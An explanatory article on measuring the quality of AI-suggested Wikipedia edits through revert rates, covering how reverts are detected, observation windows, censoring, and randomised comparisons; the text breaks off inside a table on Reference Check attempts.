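# Using Wikipedia Reverts to Judge AI-Suggested Edits

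## How AI suggestions reach Wikipedia and how editors review them

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and correct, in several hundred language editions. Almost anyone can change almost any page. In recent years, some edits have been AI-suggested, meaning that an AI system found what to change, drafted the change, or both, and a person accepted and published it. For example, a machine-learning model may pick out a sentence that reads like advertising, propose a link or write a whole paragraph.

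A revert is an edit that undoes one or more earlier edits. The revert rate of a set of published edits is the share that other volunteer editors revert within a stated time. Revert rates are easy to compute, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia and builds much of its software, already uses them to judge its own suggestion tools. It is less clear how much anyone can infer about the quality of an AI suggestion from whether editors reverted it.

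### Publishing, reviewing and undoing an edit

When an editor publishes an edit, the software saves a new version of the page, called a revision, and on most pages readers see it immediately. Earlier revisions remain in the page history, which lists revisions in order, each with its time, the account that saved it and any edit summary (a short, optional note explaining the change). The software can also add change tags, labels that show, for example, which tool produced an edit. Anyone can compare two revisions side by side in a view called a diff.

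Editors review edits after they are published. A public page of recent changes lists the latest edits across the site, and editors use it to find mistakes and to spot and revert vandalism, according to Wikipedia's help page *Help:Recent changes*. Volunteers called patrollers work through this list and revert bad edits. On many wikis they can mark an edit as "patrolled", which saves several people from checking the same edit, according to *Help:Patrolled edits*; trusted users' edits can be marked automatically. Other editors keep a watchlist, a personal list of pages whose changes they want to see. Anti-vandalism bots also scan new edits and often revert the most obvious vandalism before anyone has seen it.

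Nobody is assigned to review each edit. An insult in a famous person's biography may be removed within seconds, while a plausible wrong date in an obscure biography can last for years. Some wikis use an extension called Flagged Revisions, which lets experienced editors approve changes before ordinary readers see them, but most edits go live first and are reviewed later, if at all. A revert may therefore come long after the edit, and some edits may remain only because nobody has read them.

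Editors can revert in several ways. They can open an old revision and publish it again, which removes every later edit, including good ones. The undo link removes one edit and keeps the later ones, provided that they do not overlap with it in the text. It also fills in a default edit summary, which the editor can change. Rollback, the fastest method, is available to administrators and editors with special permission. It removes, in one click, all the most recent consecutive edits by the last person to change the page. Because its automatic summary gives no reason, editors by custom use it mostly for obvious vandalism. Editors can also delete the unwanted words by hand. Wikipedia's *Help:Reverting* page counts any method that returns some or all of a page to a previous version as reverting.

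Every revert, whatever the method, creates a new revision. The page history keeps both the original edit and the revert, with their times and account names, so researchers can count reverts long afterward.

Wikipedia's customs also discourage reverting. According to the same help page, editors should first consider improving the edit or reverting only part of it, and reverting good-faith work can lead to a temporary block. A reviewer who finds a clumsy sentence or a slightly wrong link therefore has good reason to fix it instead, and the fix doesn't count as a revert.

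### From a flagged sentence to a pasted paragraph

*Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP that the site does not trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing articles. So AI-suggested edits go through a person before they reach the page, though how much that person contributes varies greatly.

Revise Tone is at one end of the range, where AI finds the passage and a person does the writing. It belongs to a family of tools for newcomers. *Structured Tasks*, a slide deck by Kirsten Stoller, a product manager at the Foundation, describes these tools as guided workflows that break editing into small steps. For Revise Tone, a model scans articles for promotional language, including "peacock terms", words such as "legendary" that praise a subject without informing the reader. The newcomer picks a task from a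 personal homepage. The visual editor, which works much like a word processor, then opens with the flagged sentence in focus and guidance beside it (Michael, 2025, *Create a minimal implementation for the Revise Tone Suggested Edits task type*). The newcomer rewrites the sentence and saves.

The model flags the problem, and newcomers do seem to need that help. In early user tests, summarised by the Wikimedia Foundation in *Improve Tone*, participants looked over an article about dolphins that contained the word "great", and only one of them identified it as not neutral. The others thought first about facts, readability and pictures. But the newcomer writes all of the replacement wording, so a later revert has at least two possible explanations: the model flagged a sentence that was fine, or it flagged a bad one and the newcomer made it worse.

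Add a link uses AI to propose small, complete edits that a person only has to accept. The tool has been rolling out to Wikipedia's language editions since June 2021. It shows a newcomer an article with two to ten words or phrases marked, each with a proposed link to another article. The newcomer accepts, rejects or skips each link, sees the choices listed on a final screen, and publishes all the accepted links as a single edit with one more click. The official help page, MediaWiki's *Help:Growth/Tools/Add a link*, describes the suggestions as "about 75% correct" and tells newcomers not to link common words, to check that each link goes to the right article, and to skip any they are unsure of.

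That figure makes the newcomer's judgement important. Suppose newcomers see 100 suggested links, 75 of them right, and accept all the right ones along with 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The published links then contain 10 errors in 85, or about 12%, less than half the model's error rate of 25%. A low revert rate would be partly due to the newcomers' judgement. The page history doesn't record the suggestions they reject.

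Editors make a similar judgement about machine-written short descriptions. A short description is the phrase that appears under an article's title in search results, such as "Territory of Canada" for Yukon. In *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App*, Šakota, Brant and colleagues (2026) report a pilot with a language model named Descartes. Editors who were about to write a description could reveal two suggestions from the model. Choosing one filled the text field, and the editor could then publish it unchanged, edit it, or delete it and start again. Here too the editor made a difference. Volunteers later graded the published suggestions from 1 to 5. Although the same model wrote them all, those chosen by editors with fewer than 50 edits averaged 3.6, while those chosen by more experienced editors averaged 4.4.

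In the most extreme case, someone asks a chatbot outside Wikipedia for a paragraph, pastes it into the ordinary editor and publishes it. English Wikipedia now prohibits this (IBTimes UK, *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, 2026), but it still happens, and WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group founded in 2023, looks for the results. A Taiwanese news report, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), gives one of the group's examples. The article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* contained AI-written paragraphs that cited real but off-topic German and French references, and the French one was about a different creature. A reviewer who checked only that the sources existed would have let the passage stand.

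### Which of these edits an evaluator can find

Computing a revert rate requires a list of the edits, which change tags provide for the Wikimedia Foundation's own tools. A Revise Tone edit is tagged with "Visual edit", "Newcomer task" and "Suggested: revise tone". According to the Foundation's *Revise Tone* specification, the tags are meant to help patrollers and researchers tell these edits from others and track their revert rates. Add a link edits carry a similar tag. Everyone can see the tags in the list of recent changes and in diffs, as the Foundation notes in its plans for explaining them to moderators. Editors deciding whether to revert a tagged edit can therefore see that it came from a newcomer task, and this may make them more lenient or more suspicious.

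An edit can also carry an AI tag without changing the text the AI flagged. During testing, somebody reported as a fault that Revise Tone tags appeared on edits unrelated to the flagged sentence. A reply in Wikimedia Foundation's *[QA task] Revise Tone* explained that this was deliberate, because the tag records where the task began, and Revise Tone gives newcomers the full editor, in which they can change anything. A colleague had earlier opposed tagging such edits, arguing that it would confuse reviewers. An evaluator who counts reverts of "Revise Tone edits" will therefore include some that concern text the model never flagged.

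Pasted AI text has no such tag. Wikipedia's software receives only the finished text, so the AI's role is undisclosed unless the editor mentions it in the edit summary. Volunteers look for AI text by checking for telltale phrasing, reviewing the account's other recent additions and seeing whether the cited sources support the text. Detection programs help, but 林 notes that they miss some AI text and flag some human writing, and that a high score is not valid grounds for speedy deletion. Nobody therefore has a full list of pasted passages. The ones volunteers have found are those that looked suspicious, so their revert rate would be weak evidence about the rest.

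### Why evaluators count reverts

There are other ways to judge suggestions. Experts can grade them against the sources and the site's rules. Volunteers did this for the Wikimedia Foundation when they checked the link algorithm by hand. Among other problems, they found that it had linked the second appearance of Ibn Khaldun's name in an article instead of the first. A program can also score suggestions, for instance by measuring how closely a machine-written description matches one that a person wrote earlier. Or the evaluator can count how often users accept the tool's suggestions.

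Expert grading is slow and takes up skilled people's time. Automatic scoring is fast, but it rewards similarity to a reference text, which may itself be poor. Acceptance can be recorded immediately and without extra work, but the judgment comes from the person the tool is supposed to help, often a newcomer who does not know the rules. The Wikimedia Foundation's *When a Link Suggestion is reverted* describes how the Add a link tool kept proposing that the article on Cecil Duncan link to a hockey association that existed from 1906 to 1909, when the article was referring to a similarly named body from the 1940s. Newcomers accepted the link, which the system recorded as a success, but an experienced editor removed it three times.

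That editor's reverts contained the information that the newcomers' acceptances lacked, which is much of the appeal of using reverts to judge AI suggestions. Reverts are public, so anyone can check the count. They require no extra work from the evaluator, because volunteers already make them while looking after the encyclopedia. These volunteers have a stake in the page and edit the real article under their own account names. However, the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledges that Add a link creates extra work for patrollers and sometimes frustrates them, and English Wikipedia's community asked for a gradual introduction.

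The Wikimedia Foundation uses reverts to evaluate its editing tools. Its *Product Analytics* plan for testing Revise Tone defines a "constructive edit" as one that nobody reverts within 48 hours of publication, and the goal is to get more of them from people with fewer than 100 edits. A trial of another tool, Suggestion Mode, began in May 2026 on about 15 Wikipedias, again with un-reverted edits as the main outcome, according to Wikipedia's tech news page, *Wikipedia:Tech news* (2026). Revert data was also part of the case for building Revise Tone. The project page, the Wikimedia Foundation's *[EPIC] Revise Tone*, cites an October 2024 analysis of content that newer volunteers added to English Wikipedia. Editors reverted 22% of the additions that contained peacock words, a rate 46.7% higher than for additions without them, which implies that they reverted about 15% of the others. The gap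 suggests that peacock words lead to reverts, but people who write promotional prose may well make other mistakes too, and the reverts could have been for those.

Calling an edit "constructive" because it lasted two days overstates what its survival shows. In the Descartes pilot, editors published 2,125 of the model's descriptions, and other editors reverted 20 during the whole experiment, just under 1%. Volunteer graders, who had to look at every description in their sample, said they would revert 2.3% of the accepted suggestions and rewrite another 25%. The figures do not measure quite the same thing, because Šakota and colleagues asked the graders what they would do in a hypothetical case and told them to reserve "revert" for descriptions too bad to be worth fixing. Still, the 20 reverts alone would not have shown that graders thought a quarter of the descriptions needed rewriting.

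A bad suggestion leads to a revert only if the user accepts it and another editor comes across it, recognises the fault, and chooses to undo the edit rather than repair it. Suppose editors revert 6% of a tool's edits. That rate could mean that 6% were faulty and reviewers reverted them all, or that 30% were faulty and reviewers reverted one in five. Reviewers also revert some edits that had no fault in them.

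## Finding reverts in the page history and choosing how long to wait

To compute a revert rate, an evaluator has to find out whether another editor reverted each AI-suggested edit, and how soon. It is best to save the list of tagged edits, with their revision numbers, soon after the edits go live. When administrators delete an article, its history disappears from public view, so a list drawn up months later will leave out edits on pages deleted by then.

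Matching edits to reverts is hard, even for the Wikimedia Foundation's own staff. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Spike* on full-history revert detection (2026), a task on the Foundation's public work tracker, a commenter describes checking a sample of English Wikipedia edits that the Foundation's history table listed as reverted more than 48 hours after publication. Half of them were false positives.

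### Comparing checksums

MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, stores a checksum with every revision, which is a short string computed from the text. Identical texts have the same checksum, and changing even one comma changes it. This makes it easy to find identity reverts, which return a page to exactly the text of an earlier version. A program goes through the page history in order and looks for each new checksum among those of the preceding revisions. If it finds a match, the new revision restored the earlier version, and every edit between the two counts as reverted.

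Suppose a newcomer accepts an AI-suggested link on a page, changing its text from version A to version B. Somebody else then fixes a typo, which gives version C. A patroller opens version A in the page history and publishes it again. The last checksum equals the first, so the program marks both the link and the typo fix as reverted, although the patroller may never have noticed the typo fix. A good AI-suggested link can also be marked as reverted this way if a vandal edits the page next and a patroller restores a version from before both edits. The number of edits each revert removed is therefore worth recording.

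Programs usually search only the last 15 revisions, the default in mwreverts, the Python library Halfaker released for this purpose (*MediaWiki Reverts*, 2015). Some analyses search only five, according to the Wikimedia research page *Research:Revert*. The limit acts as a second observation window, measured in edits instead of hours. Fifteen edits can take an hour on an article about breaking news and ten years on an article about an obscure beetle.

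Now suppose the patroller removes only the link and keeps the typo fix. The page has its original wording minus the typo, and no earlier version had exactly that text. No checksum matches, so the link appears to still be on the page even though it was removed.

In *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia*, DeDeo (2014) calls this the distant revert problem and measures it on the heavily edited article about George W. Bush. Besides matching checksums, DeDeo looked for edits whose changes were the exact opposite of an earlier edit's, which raised the number of reverts found from 14,976 to 15,982, or by about 7%. But some of the additional reverts may not be rejections. In one of DeDeo's examples, an editor deletes the sentence "He was against political polarization" after someone else has added that George Washington warned against political parties. The deleted sentence may have been true and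 just become redundant.

Checksums also miss reverts in which a reviewer restores an old version and changes something else before saving, and they find partial reverts only by accident. *Research:Revert* cites two estimates of how many reverts checksums find. A 2007 study by Kittur and colleagues suggested 94%. *Revisiting reverts* (Flöck, Vrandecic and Simperl, 2012) compared the texts themselves and found 12% more reverts than checksums did, all of them full reverts combined with another change. By that estimate, checksums find about 89% of full reverts.

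Partial reverts matter for Add a link because a newcomer publishes all the accepted links as one edit. If the edit contains a single bad link and a reviewer deletes it by hand before anyone else changes the page, the text returns to version A and the edit counts as reverted. If the edit also contains three good links and the reviewer leaves them in, the text doesn't match version A and the edit doesn't count as reverted. So whether a bad link counts as an error can depend on how many good links the newcomer accepted with it.

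### Adding MediaWiki's own tags

MediaWiki also tags many reverts as editors make them. According to its *Manual:Reverts*, the software tags the reverting edit as an undo, a rollback or a manual revert, and it can tag the edits the revert removed as "reverted". The undo tag solves part of the problem above because it applies even when the reviewer keeps a later edit. But if the reviewer changes anything in the text before saving, the software doesn't treat the edit as an undo. The manual revert tag requires an exact match with one of the last 15 revisions by default, so it fails in the same cases as the checksum method.

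For the page with the AI-suggested link and the typo fix, the result depends on how the reviewer removes the link:

| What the reviewer does | Checksum match | MediaWiki's tag on the new edit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes version A again | Yes | Manual revert |
| Undoes the link, keeps the typo fix | No | Undo |
| Undoes the link, keeps the typo fix and rewords a sentence before saving | No | None |
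| Deletes the link by hand, keeps the typo fix | No | None |

To find the cases in the last two rows, an evaluator has to look at the text itself, for instance by checking whether the link is still there at the end of the window.

The "reverted" tag can also be delayed or missing on wikis that use patrolling. MediaWiki adds it immediately only if the person reverting has the right to have their own edits automatically marked as patrolled. Otherwise, it adds the tag once somebody patrols the revert. On some wikis that have patrolling switched on but rarely use it, many reverted edits never get the tag. A difference between two language editions in the share of tagged edits might therefore reflect how diligently their volunteers patrol.

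Checksums can indicate reverts that never happened. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate Time to Revert data in the datalake* describes two causes. The first is that moving or protecting a page creates a new revision with unchanged text, so its checksum matches the previous one and the Foundation's table counts a revert. The second is missing checksums. On one English Wikipedia article, two revisions three months apart had blank checksums, one of them because the revision had been deleted. The table counted the blanks as a match and listed every edit in between as reverted.

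Wikimedia Phabricator's *Spike* on dropping the 90-day limit (2026) describes how the Foundation's engineers dealt with both faults when they rewrote the detection program. The new version ignores blank checksums and revisions that change nothing. An early draft failed on the simplest history, in which version A becomes B and then A again. The engineers' tests missed this because the test histories left out version B. Anyone who writes such a program should first run it on a few short histories with obvious answers, including the one with the link and the typo fix.

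For recent edits, tags are a better starting point than checksums. In the sample, the analyst who reported the faulty matches found no real reverts that checksums had caught but tags had missed. But the "reverted" tag dates only from 2020, and it doesn't record who made the revert or when, so the evaluator still has to check the page history.

### Who reverted the edit, and did the revert last?

Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026) did this search on a large scale in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* For 14 days, they followed the edits of newcomers to English Wikipedia who had asked a volunteer mentor a question. These edits were not specifically AI-suggested, but the method is the same. The newcomers' article edits included 16,381 with the "reverted" tag. For each one, they searched the page history for a later revision that restored an earlier version or used the undo function,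 and they found one for 98.6%. Most of the remaining 230 or so edits were on pages that administrators had since deleted.

Of the reverts found, 12,666 came within 48 hours, and in 1,375 of these cases the newcomers had reverted themselves. A newcomer may, for example, notice that a change has broken the formatting and undo it. Half of these self-reverts came within 1 minute and 83% within 10 minutes, while the median for reverts by other editors was 105 minutes. Zhou and colleagues left out both the original edit and the self-revert because no other editor had judged them. Counting self-reverts as rejections would have raised the number of rejections within 48 hours by 12%. This distortion is likely to be larger with a shorter observation window, since self-reverts happen so fast.

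A newcomer who reverts their own AI-suggested edit may have looked at the published page and realised that the suggestion was wrong. An evaluator can usefully report the number of these self-reverts separately, but they don't belong in a measure of what other editors thought.

Finding the reverting edit should become easier. In July 2026 the Foundation's engineers tested an addition to the live feed of page changes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *mediawiki.page_change.v1 event*. For each revert, it gives the method, the version restored, and the oldest and newest edits removed. An evaluator can use the oldest and newest edits to see whether a patroller removed the AI-suggested edit alone or as part of a longer series.

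If a patroller removes an AI-suggested link and another editor puts it back an hour later, the edit that first added the link may still carry the "reverted" tag. A commenter on Wikimedia Phabricator believed that the software never removes the tag. Nearly identical disputes can also end up tagged differently, because MediaWiki does not add the tag if another editor has already undone the revert by the time somebody patrols it.

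The analyst who examined the Foundation's revert data advises leaving out reverts that were themselves reverted, because they often belong to an edit war and it is hard to tell who was acting in good faith. *Research:Revert* cites a 2017 study by Kiesel and colleagues in which edit wars made up 11% of identity reverts. For AI suggestions, though, leaving these reverts out would discard the cases in which another editor defended the suggestion. It is better to compute the revert rate twice, once counting the restored edits as reverted and once counting them as standing. If the two rates are far apart, the evaluator should read the individual cases.

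Researchers also have to decide how to count edits on deleted pages. Zhou and colleagues counted tagged edits on these pages as rejected, and got the same results when they counted them as kept. For AI-suggested edits, the right choice depends on what the AI contributed. When administrators delete an article because its subject is too obscure, the deletion doesn't show whether an AI-suggested link in it was correct. But the deletion may well be a judgement on the AI's work if a chatbot wrote most of the article.

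### Why the share of people with a reverted edit misleads

The share of a tool's users who had any edit reverted goes up when people edit more, even if their edits are no worse. Suppose other editors revert one in five edits, whoever makes them. A person who makes one edit has a 20% chance of a revert. The chance of at least one revert is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) for someone who makes five edits and 89% for someone who makes ten. A tool that makes editing easier would look harmful by this measure simply because people used it more.

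Zhou and colleagues estimated that newcomers who got a reply from a mentor edited more than similar newcomers who did not. The reply did not change the share of newcomers who edited but had fewer than 80% of their edits kept by other editors. When they instead counted newcomers who had any edit reverted, the reply raised the share by 0.8 percentage points. They concluded that this increase reflected extra activity, and they decided against using "any edit reverted" as a measure of quality.

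The ordinary revert rate counts edits instead of people, which avoids this problem, but a handful of very active people can largely determine it. In the same data, the most active 1% of newcomers made half of all article edits. Averaging each person's own revert rate gives everyone who edited equal weight, and it is sensible to report both figures.

### How long to wait

Waiting longer after an edit catches more reverts but delays the result. The usual wait is 48 hours, which both the Revise Tone plan and Zhou and colleagues use. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, a report on a feature that prompts editors to add citations, also uses it to define a constructive edit. *Research:Revert* justifies the cutoff with a 2013 study by Geiger and Halfaker, which suggested that nearly all reverts on English Wikipedia happen within two days.

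Newer figures make 48 hours look less complete. The Foundation's engineers counted 467 million reverted revisions across all its wikis and their full history, using checksums:

| Time since the edit | Share of the reverts made by then |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 55% |
| 7 days | 62% |
| 30 days | 70% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| 1 year | 87% |

Reverts are faster than these figures suggest, because false matches are especially common at long delays. Many of the real late reverts also had little to do with quality. On Wiktionary, the Foundation's dictionary project, editors once added links to other language editions by hand. These links were correct when added, but editors later removed them all when a central database called Wikidata replaced them.

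The commenter who found the false matches repeated the count using only edits tagged "reverted". Of those reverts, 70% came within 48 hours, and 78% did on the Wikipedias alone. Zhou and colleagues' data give almost the same result, with 12,666 of 16,381, or about 77%. The true share is probably somewhat lower because the data miss some late reverts. The software finds a manual revert only if it comes within 15 revisions, so it misses some late ones on busy pages. An edit made a week before the data were collected is also counted only if it was reverted within that week.

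If AI-suggested edits follow the same pattern, a tool with a revert rate of 6% after 48 hours would end up at about 7.7% (6 divided by 0.78). But they may not, because much of what patrollers revert quickly is obvious vandalism, whereas a faulty AI suggestion usually looks reasonable. A reviewer needs some knowledge of the subject to see that a link goes to the wrong one of two similarly named hockey associations, and some errors survive for months. A 48-hour window could therefore miss a larger share of reverts for AI-suggested edits than for other edits.

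A commenter on Phabricator argued for a short wait, because reverts long after publication generally reflect a change in norms or context rather than a bad edit. The commenter suggested that the best rule for identifying bad edits might be to count only reverts within 48 hours or 15 revisions. This rule is reasonable for vandalism, but for AI suggestions it would exclude late discoveries of real errors along with the irrelevant late reverts. Finding out how many there are of each requires reading a sample.

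The window should depend on the purpose. Evaluations of Automoderator, a tool that automatically reverts likely vandalism, focus on damage that readers see before anyone removes it. So one plan, Wikimedia Phabricator's *What is the efficiency of Automoderator in countering vandalism on wikis?*, counts reverts within 12 hours, and a related Wikimedia Foundation plan counts them within 24. The Foundation also measures how long reverts take, up to seven days. A team deciding whether to switch off a failing suggestion tool can act on the 48-hour rate. It can wait for the 30-day rate before extending the tool to more wikis. The team should choose both windows before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the one that makes the tool look best.

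With longer windows, plotting the reverts by date also helps, because a single bulk operation could far outnumber the ordinary reverts of a small tool's edits. On 1 April 2026, the Foundation's table recorded more than a million reverts on English Wikipedia of edits from earlier months. The engineers suspected a mass revert and wanted to investigate before relying on the data.

### Edits that have had less time to be reverted

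Editors have had only one day to revert an edit published yesterday, compared with thirty for an edit from last month. If the recent edit hasn't been reverted yet, statisticians call it censored, because observation stopped too early to show its eventual outcome. If an evaluator counts such edits as permanent, the revert rate will be too low, and a tool will seem to improve whenever many of its edits are new.

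Ready-made datasets can miss later reverts. The Foundation's engineers give the example of an edit made on 28 January and copied into a monthly dataset on 2 February as not reverted. If another editor reverts it on 3 February, the copy still lists it as not reverted, and an analyst who uses the copy in March could easily mistake that for the final outcome.

The simplest remedy is to include only edits observed for the whole window. Zhou and colleagues did this by leaving out newcomers whose 14-day period ended less than 48 hours before the data ended. But a 30-day revert rate then excludes all edits from the most recent month. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method from medical statistics, instead uses each edit for as long as it was observed.

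Suppose a tool has produced 1,000 edits. Evaluators have followed 500 of them for 30 days, and other editors reverted 40 on the first day and 20 later. Evaluators have followed the other 500 for only one day, and other editors reverted 40 of those. Dividing the 100 reverts by the 1,000 edits gives a naive revert rate of 10%.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate divides the time into steps. In each step, it takes the edits that are still standing and under observation and works out what share of them survive the step. Multiplying these shares gives the share still standing at the end:

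- On the first day, all 1,000 edits are under observation and 80 are reverted, so 920 out of 1,000, or 92%, survive.
- After the first day, only the older batch is under observation. It has 460 edits still standing, of which 20 are reverted by day 30, so 440 out of 460, or 95.7%, survive.
- Multiplying the two gives 0.92 × 0.957 = 0.88. An estimated 88% of edits are still standing after 30 days, so the 30-day revert rate is 12%.

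In general, if *n* edits are standing and under observation just before some moment, and other editors revert *d* of them at that moment, the share that survives is 1 − *d*/*n*. The method multiplies these shares over every moment when a revert occurs. In the example, we can treat days 2 to 30 as one step because no edit leaves observation during that time.

The older batch alone also gives 12%, since 60 of its 500 edits were reverted. The two figures agree because 8% of the edits in each batch were reverted on the first day. If 60 of the newer batch's edits had been reverted on the first day instead of 40, the combined survival for that day would have been 90% and the 30-day estimate 13.9%. The older batch alone would still have given 12%, which would not have shown that the recent edits were doing worse.

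The method assumes that the recent edits will later be reverted at the same rate as the older ones were. That is doubtful if the developers changed the suggestion model between the two batches, or if the tool has moved to a wiki with fewer patrollers. In those cases, it is better to estimate each batch separately and accept that the newer one has no 30-day rate yet. Nobody can revert an edit once its page is deleted, and treating the edit as censored on that day also assumes that it would otherwise have been as likely to be reverted as the rest.

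### Wikis that approve edits before readers see them

On wikis that use Flagged Revisions, where newcomers' edits wait in a queue for approval, a rejected edit still leaves a revert. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* that the system has no separate way to disapprove an edit, so the reviewer reverts the page to an earlier approved version. Both the edit and the revert stay in the page history, where they can be identified by their checksums and tags.

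It matters whether an evaluator counts all reverts or only reverts of edits that readers could see. Tran and colleagues compared 17 Wikipedias in the year before and the year after each wiki introduced the system. The number of visible edits by people without accounts that were later reverted fell steeply, by about 1.8 standard deviations of each wiki's monthly figures. The system had at most a moderate effect on the quality of contributions. An evaluator who counted only the visible reverts would have seen a large improvement, but most of the change came from reviewers catching bad edits before readers saw them.

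The queue also affects the observation window. If reviewers take a week to reach an edit, a 48-hour window will count it as constructive before anyone has looked at it. Evaluators should treat edits that are still waiting as undecided. They can start a second observation window at approval to measure how many approved edits other editors later revert. They should also avoid the month when a wiki switches the system on. Tran and colleagues found a spike in rejected edits at that point, because the system also sent older edits to reviewers.

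Reviewers can also correct a waiting edit themselves and then publish it, which leaves no revert. A faulty AI suggestion repaired this way will look like a success unless the evaluator uses the approval records to compare the newcomer's version with the approved one. These records also show when each edit was approved and whether the approval was automatic, so an evaluator can separate the edits that a reviewer approved from those that nobody has checked.

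## Comparing revert rates fairly

As of December 2021, newcomers to English Wikipedia had made 10,739 suggested edits, which they chose from a task list on their homepage. Other editors had reverted about 13% of these, compared with about 28% of newcomer edits in general, according to Wikipedia's *Growth Team features*. Taken at face value, these rates mean that following a suggestion more than halved the risk of a revert.

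But the newcomers who followed suggestions were mostly correcting language and adding links. The 28% revert rate covers newcomer edits of every kind, including new paragraphs about living people and vandalism. Edits from a list of easy tasks would probably have been reverted less often even if the suggestions were mediocre.

### What changes the baseline

An editor's experience makes a large difference to how often their edits are reverted. In *Don't Bite the Newbies*, Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011) reported that editors were reverting about 10% of all edits by 2010, that newcomers' edits were reverted more often than other people's, and that the gap had been growing.

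Revert rates also vary by device and type of edit. The table below combines figures from three Wikimedia Foundation sources. The first row comes from *FY2025/26 WE 1.1*, which set a baseline for people with 100 edits or fewer. The second comes from a later analysis of registered editors with the same level of experience. The third comes from the control group in *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki*.

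| Edits | Reverted within 48 hours, desktop | Reverted within 48 hours, mobile web |
|---|---|---|
| All article edits, all Wikipedias, February to April 2025 | 17.6% | 28.9% |
| Article edits by registered people, English Wikipedia, August 2025 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| New text with no source when the person went to publish, English Wikipedia, late 2025 | 24.5% | 43.6% |

About 37% of the edits in the first row came from mobile devices, which gives an overall revert rate of about 22%. Suppose a new tool has no effect on quality, but 90% of its users are on their phones. Its revert rate would be about 28%, making it look six points worse than average. A tool used mostly on desktop computers would look better than average, again because of the device rather than the tool.

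Revert rates also depend on the kind of page. Figures in the Wikimedia Foundation's *2021 Add a Link Experiment Analysis* (2021) imply that editors reverted about 24% of first edits to articles and their discussion pages by newcomers who had none of the Foundation's tools. Counting every kind of page lowers this to about 17%. The choice of articles matters too, since more people watch famous ones than obscure ones.

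Editors can also lower their revert rate by making more timid edits. Halfaker and colleagues used reverts as one measure of quality and saw that this could make an editor seem to improve, so they measured boldness separately, by the number of words an edit changed and by how long any words it removed had lasted in the article. AI-suggested links are among the most timid edits, so it would be fairer to compare them with links that newcomers add on their own, on the same kind of device and in similar articles.

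Even that comparison is imperfect, because newcomers who open a homepage, pick a task and read the instructions have already shown more patience than most. An evaluator can't match editors on patience, since the page history doesn't record it.

### Letting chance choose the groups

Random assignment, which software companies call A/B testing, deals with this problem. When people register, the software randomly decides whether each account gets the tool. Patient people, vandals and phone users then end up in both groups in similar proportions, as do people with traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups are large enough, any difference between them must come from the tool, directly or indirectly.

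The Foundation tested Add a link this way in 2021, starting with the Arabic, Bengali, Czech and Vietnamese Wikipedias on 27 May and adding six more in July. The data cover 130,179 new accounts up to 14 October. The software gave 20% of them none of the Foundation's features for newcomers. The rest got the homepage, 40% with Add a link as the default task and 40% with an older task that used no machine learning. The older task sent them to an article that needed links and left them to find the links themselves.

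Newcomers with Add a link had an average revert rate of 23.8% in their first two weeks, compared with 26.7% for those with no features. That is 11% lower in relative terms, a far smaller difference than the one between 13% and 28%. The Wikimedia Foundation found no significant difference between newcomers with the older task and those with no features, so the homepage alone probably does not explain the lower rate.

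The 23.8% revert rate covers all article edits by newcomers in that group, not just AI-suggested links, and many of those newcomers may never have tried the tool. The trial measured how newcomers' editing as a whole changed when the Foundation offered them Add a link, so part of the improvement may have come from people adding links instead of attempting something harder.

Random assignment also can't ensure that patrollers treat both groups' edits alike. On wikis with large numbers of Add a link edits, some patrollers had found that these edits were usually acceptable and stopped checking them as closely. The Foundation's analysts warned that this could make the revert rate artificially low.

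English Wikipedia introduced the tool later and gradually, which left some newcomers with it and some without. The Wikimedia Foundation used them as treatment and control groups, and reported that the revert rate on mobile web was 19.6% lower with the tool. The Foundation also measured constructive activation, which is the share of newcomers who made an article edit on their first day that stood for 48 hours. It was 33.7% higher with the tool.

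The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reported that the Foundation released the tool across English Wikipedia in September 2025. This left no control group, so the Foundation's analyst compared the month before 3 September with the month after. The share of edits by registered newer editors that went unreverted for 48 hours rose from 82.9% to 83.7%. There was no significant change when the analysis included unregistered editors, who could not use the tool.

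The rise of 0.8 percentage points is statistically significant but weak evidence of Add a link's effect. Across all Wikipedias, the same measure for desktop edits had risen from 81.8% in February 2025 to 82.9% in April without any such launch. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *FY 2025/26 WE 1.1*, the measure tends to rise by 1% to 2% a year on mobile web anyway, and successful tools have raised it by around 3%. A fifth of English Wikipedia's newcomers already had the tool before the launch. The Foundation cautions that this was not a controlled experiment and that other causes could be involved.

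For later launches, the Wikimedia Foundation checks whether a wiki's figures stay within 10% of those from earlier wikis. The "Add a link" tool passed this check on the Japanese, Chinese and Urdu Wikipedias in December 2025, according to the Foundation's *Growth Team* task on monitoring it. The check is a sensible way to detect a broken tool, but it can't establish that the suggestions are equally good everywhere, because volunteers on one wiki may revert less readily than those on another.

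### Edits that people abandon

A revert rate counts only published edits. If a tool makes some people give up before publishing, the edits published by people with the tool may no longer be comparable to those published by people without it, even though the software chose at random who got the tool.

One example is the trial of Reference Check on English Wikipedia from 8 November to 8 December 2025. Reference Check asks for a source when somebody is about to publish new text without one; it does not draft anything with AI. On mobile, the revert rate was 43.6% for edits that would have triggered the prompt in the control group, and 33.3% for edits that did trigger it in the test group. But the share of attempts that ended in a published edit was also lower in the test group, at 69.4% compared with 74.1%. On desktop, the revert rate was 24.5% in the control group and 22.1% in the test group,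 while the share of attempts that ended in a published edit was 94.0% and 87.6%, respectively.

Perhaps the prompt led people to write better edits. Or perhaps it drove away those who had no source, whose edits patrollers would have reverted anyway. Converting the percentages into numbers per 1,000 attempts makes it possible to see how much the second explanation could account for:

| Per 1,000 attempts | Published | Reverted | Standing after 48 hours |
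|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile, no prompt | 741 | 323 | 418 |
| Mobile, prompt | 694 | 231 | 463 |
| Desktop, no prompt | 940 | 230 | 710 |
| Desktop, prompt | 876 | 194 | 682 |

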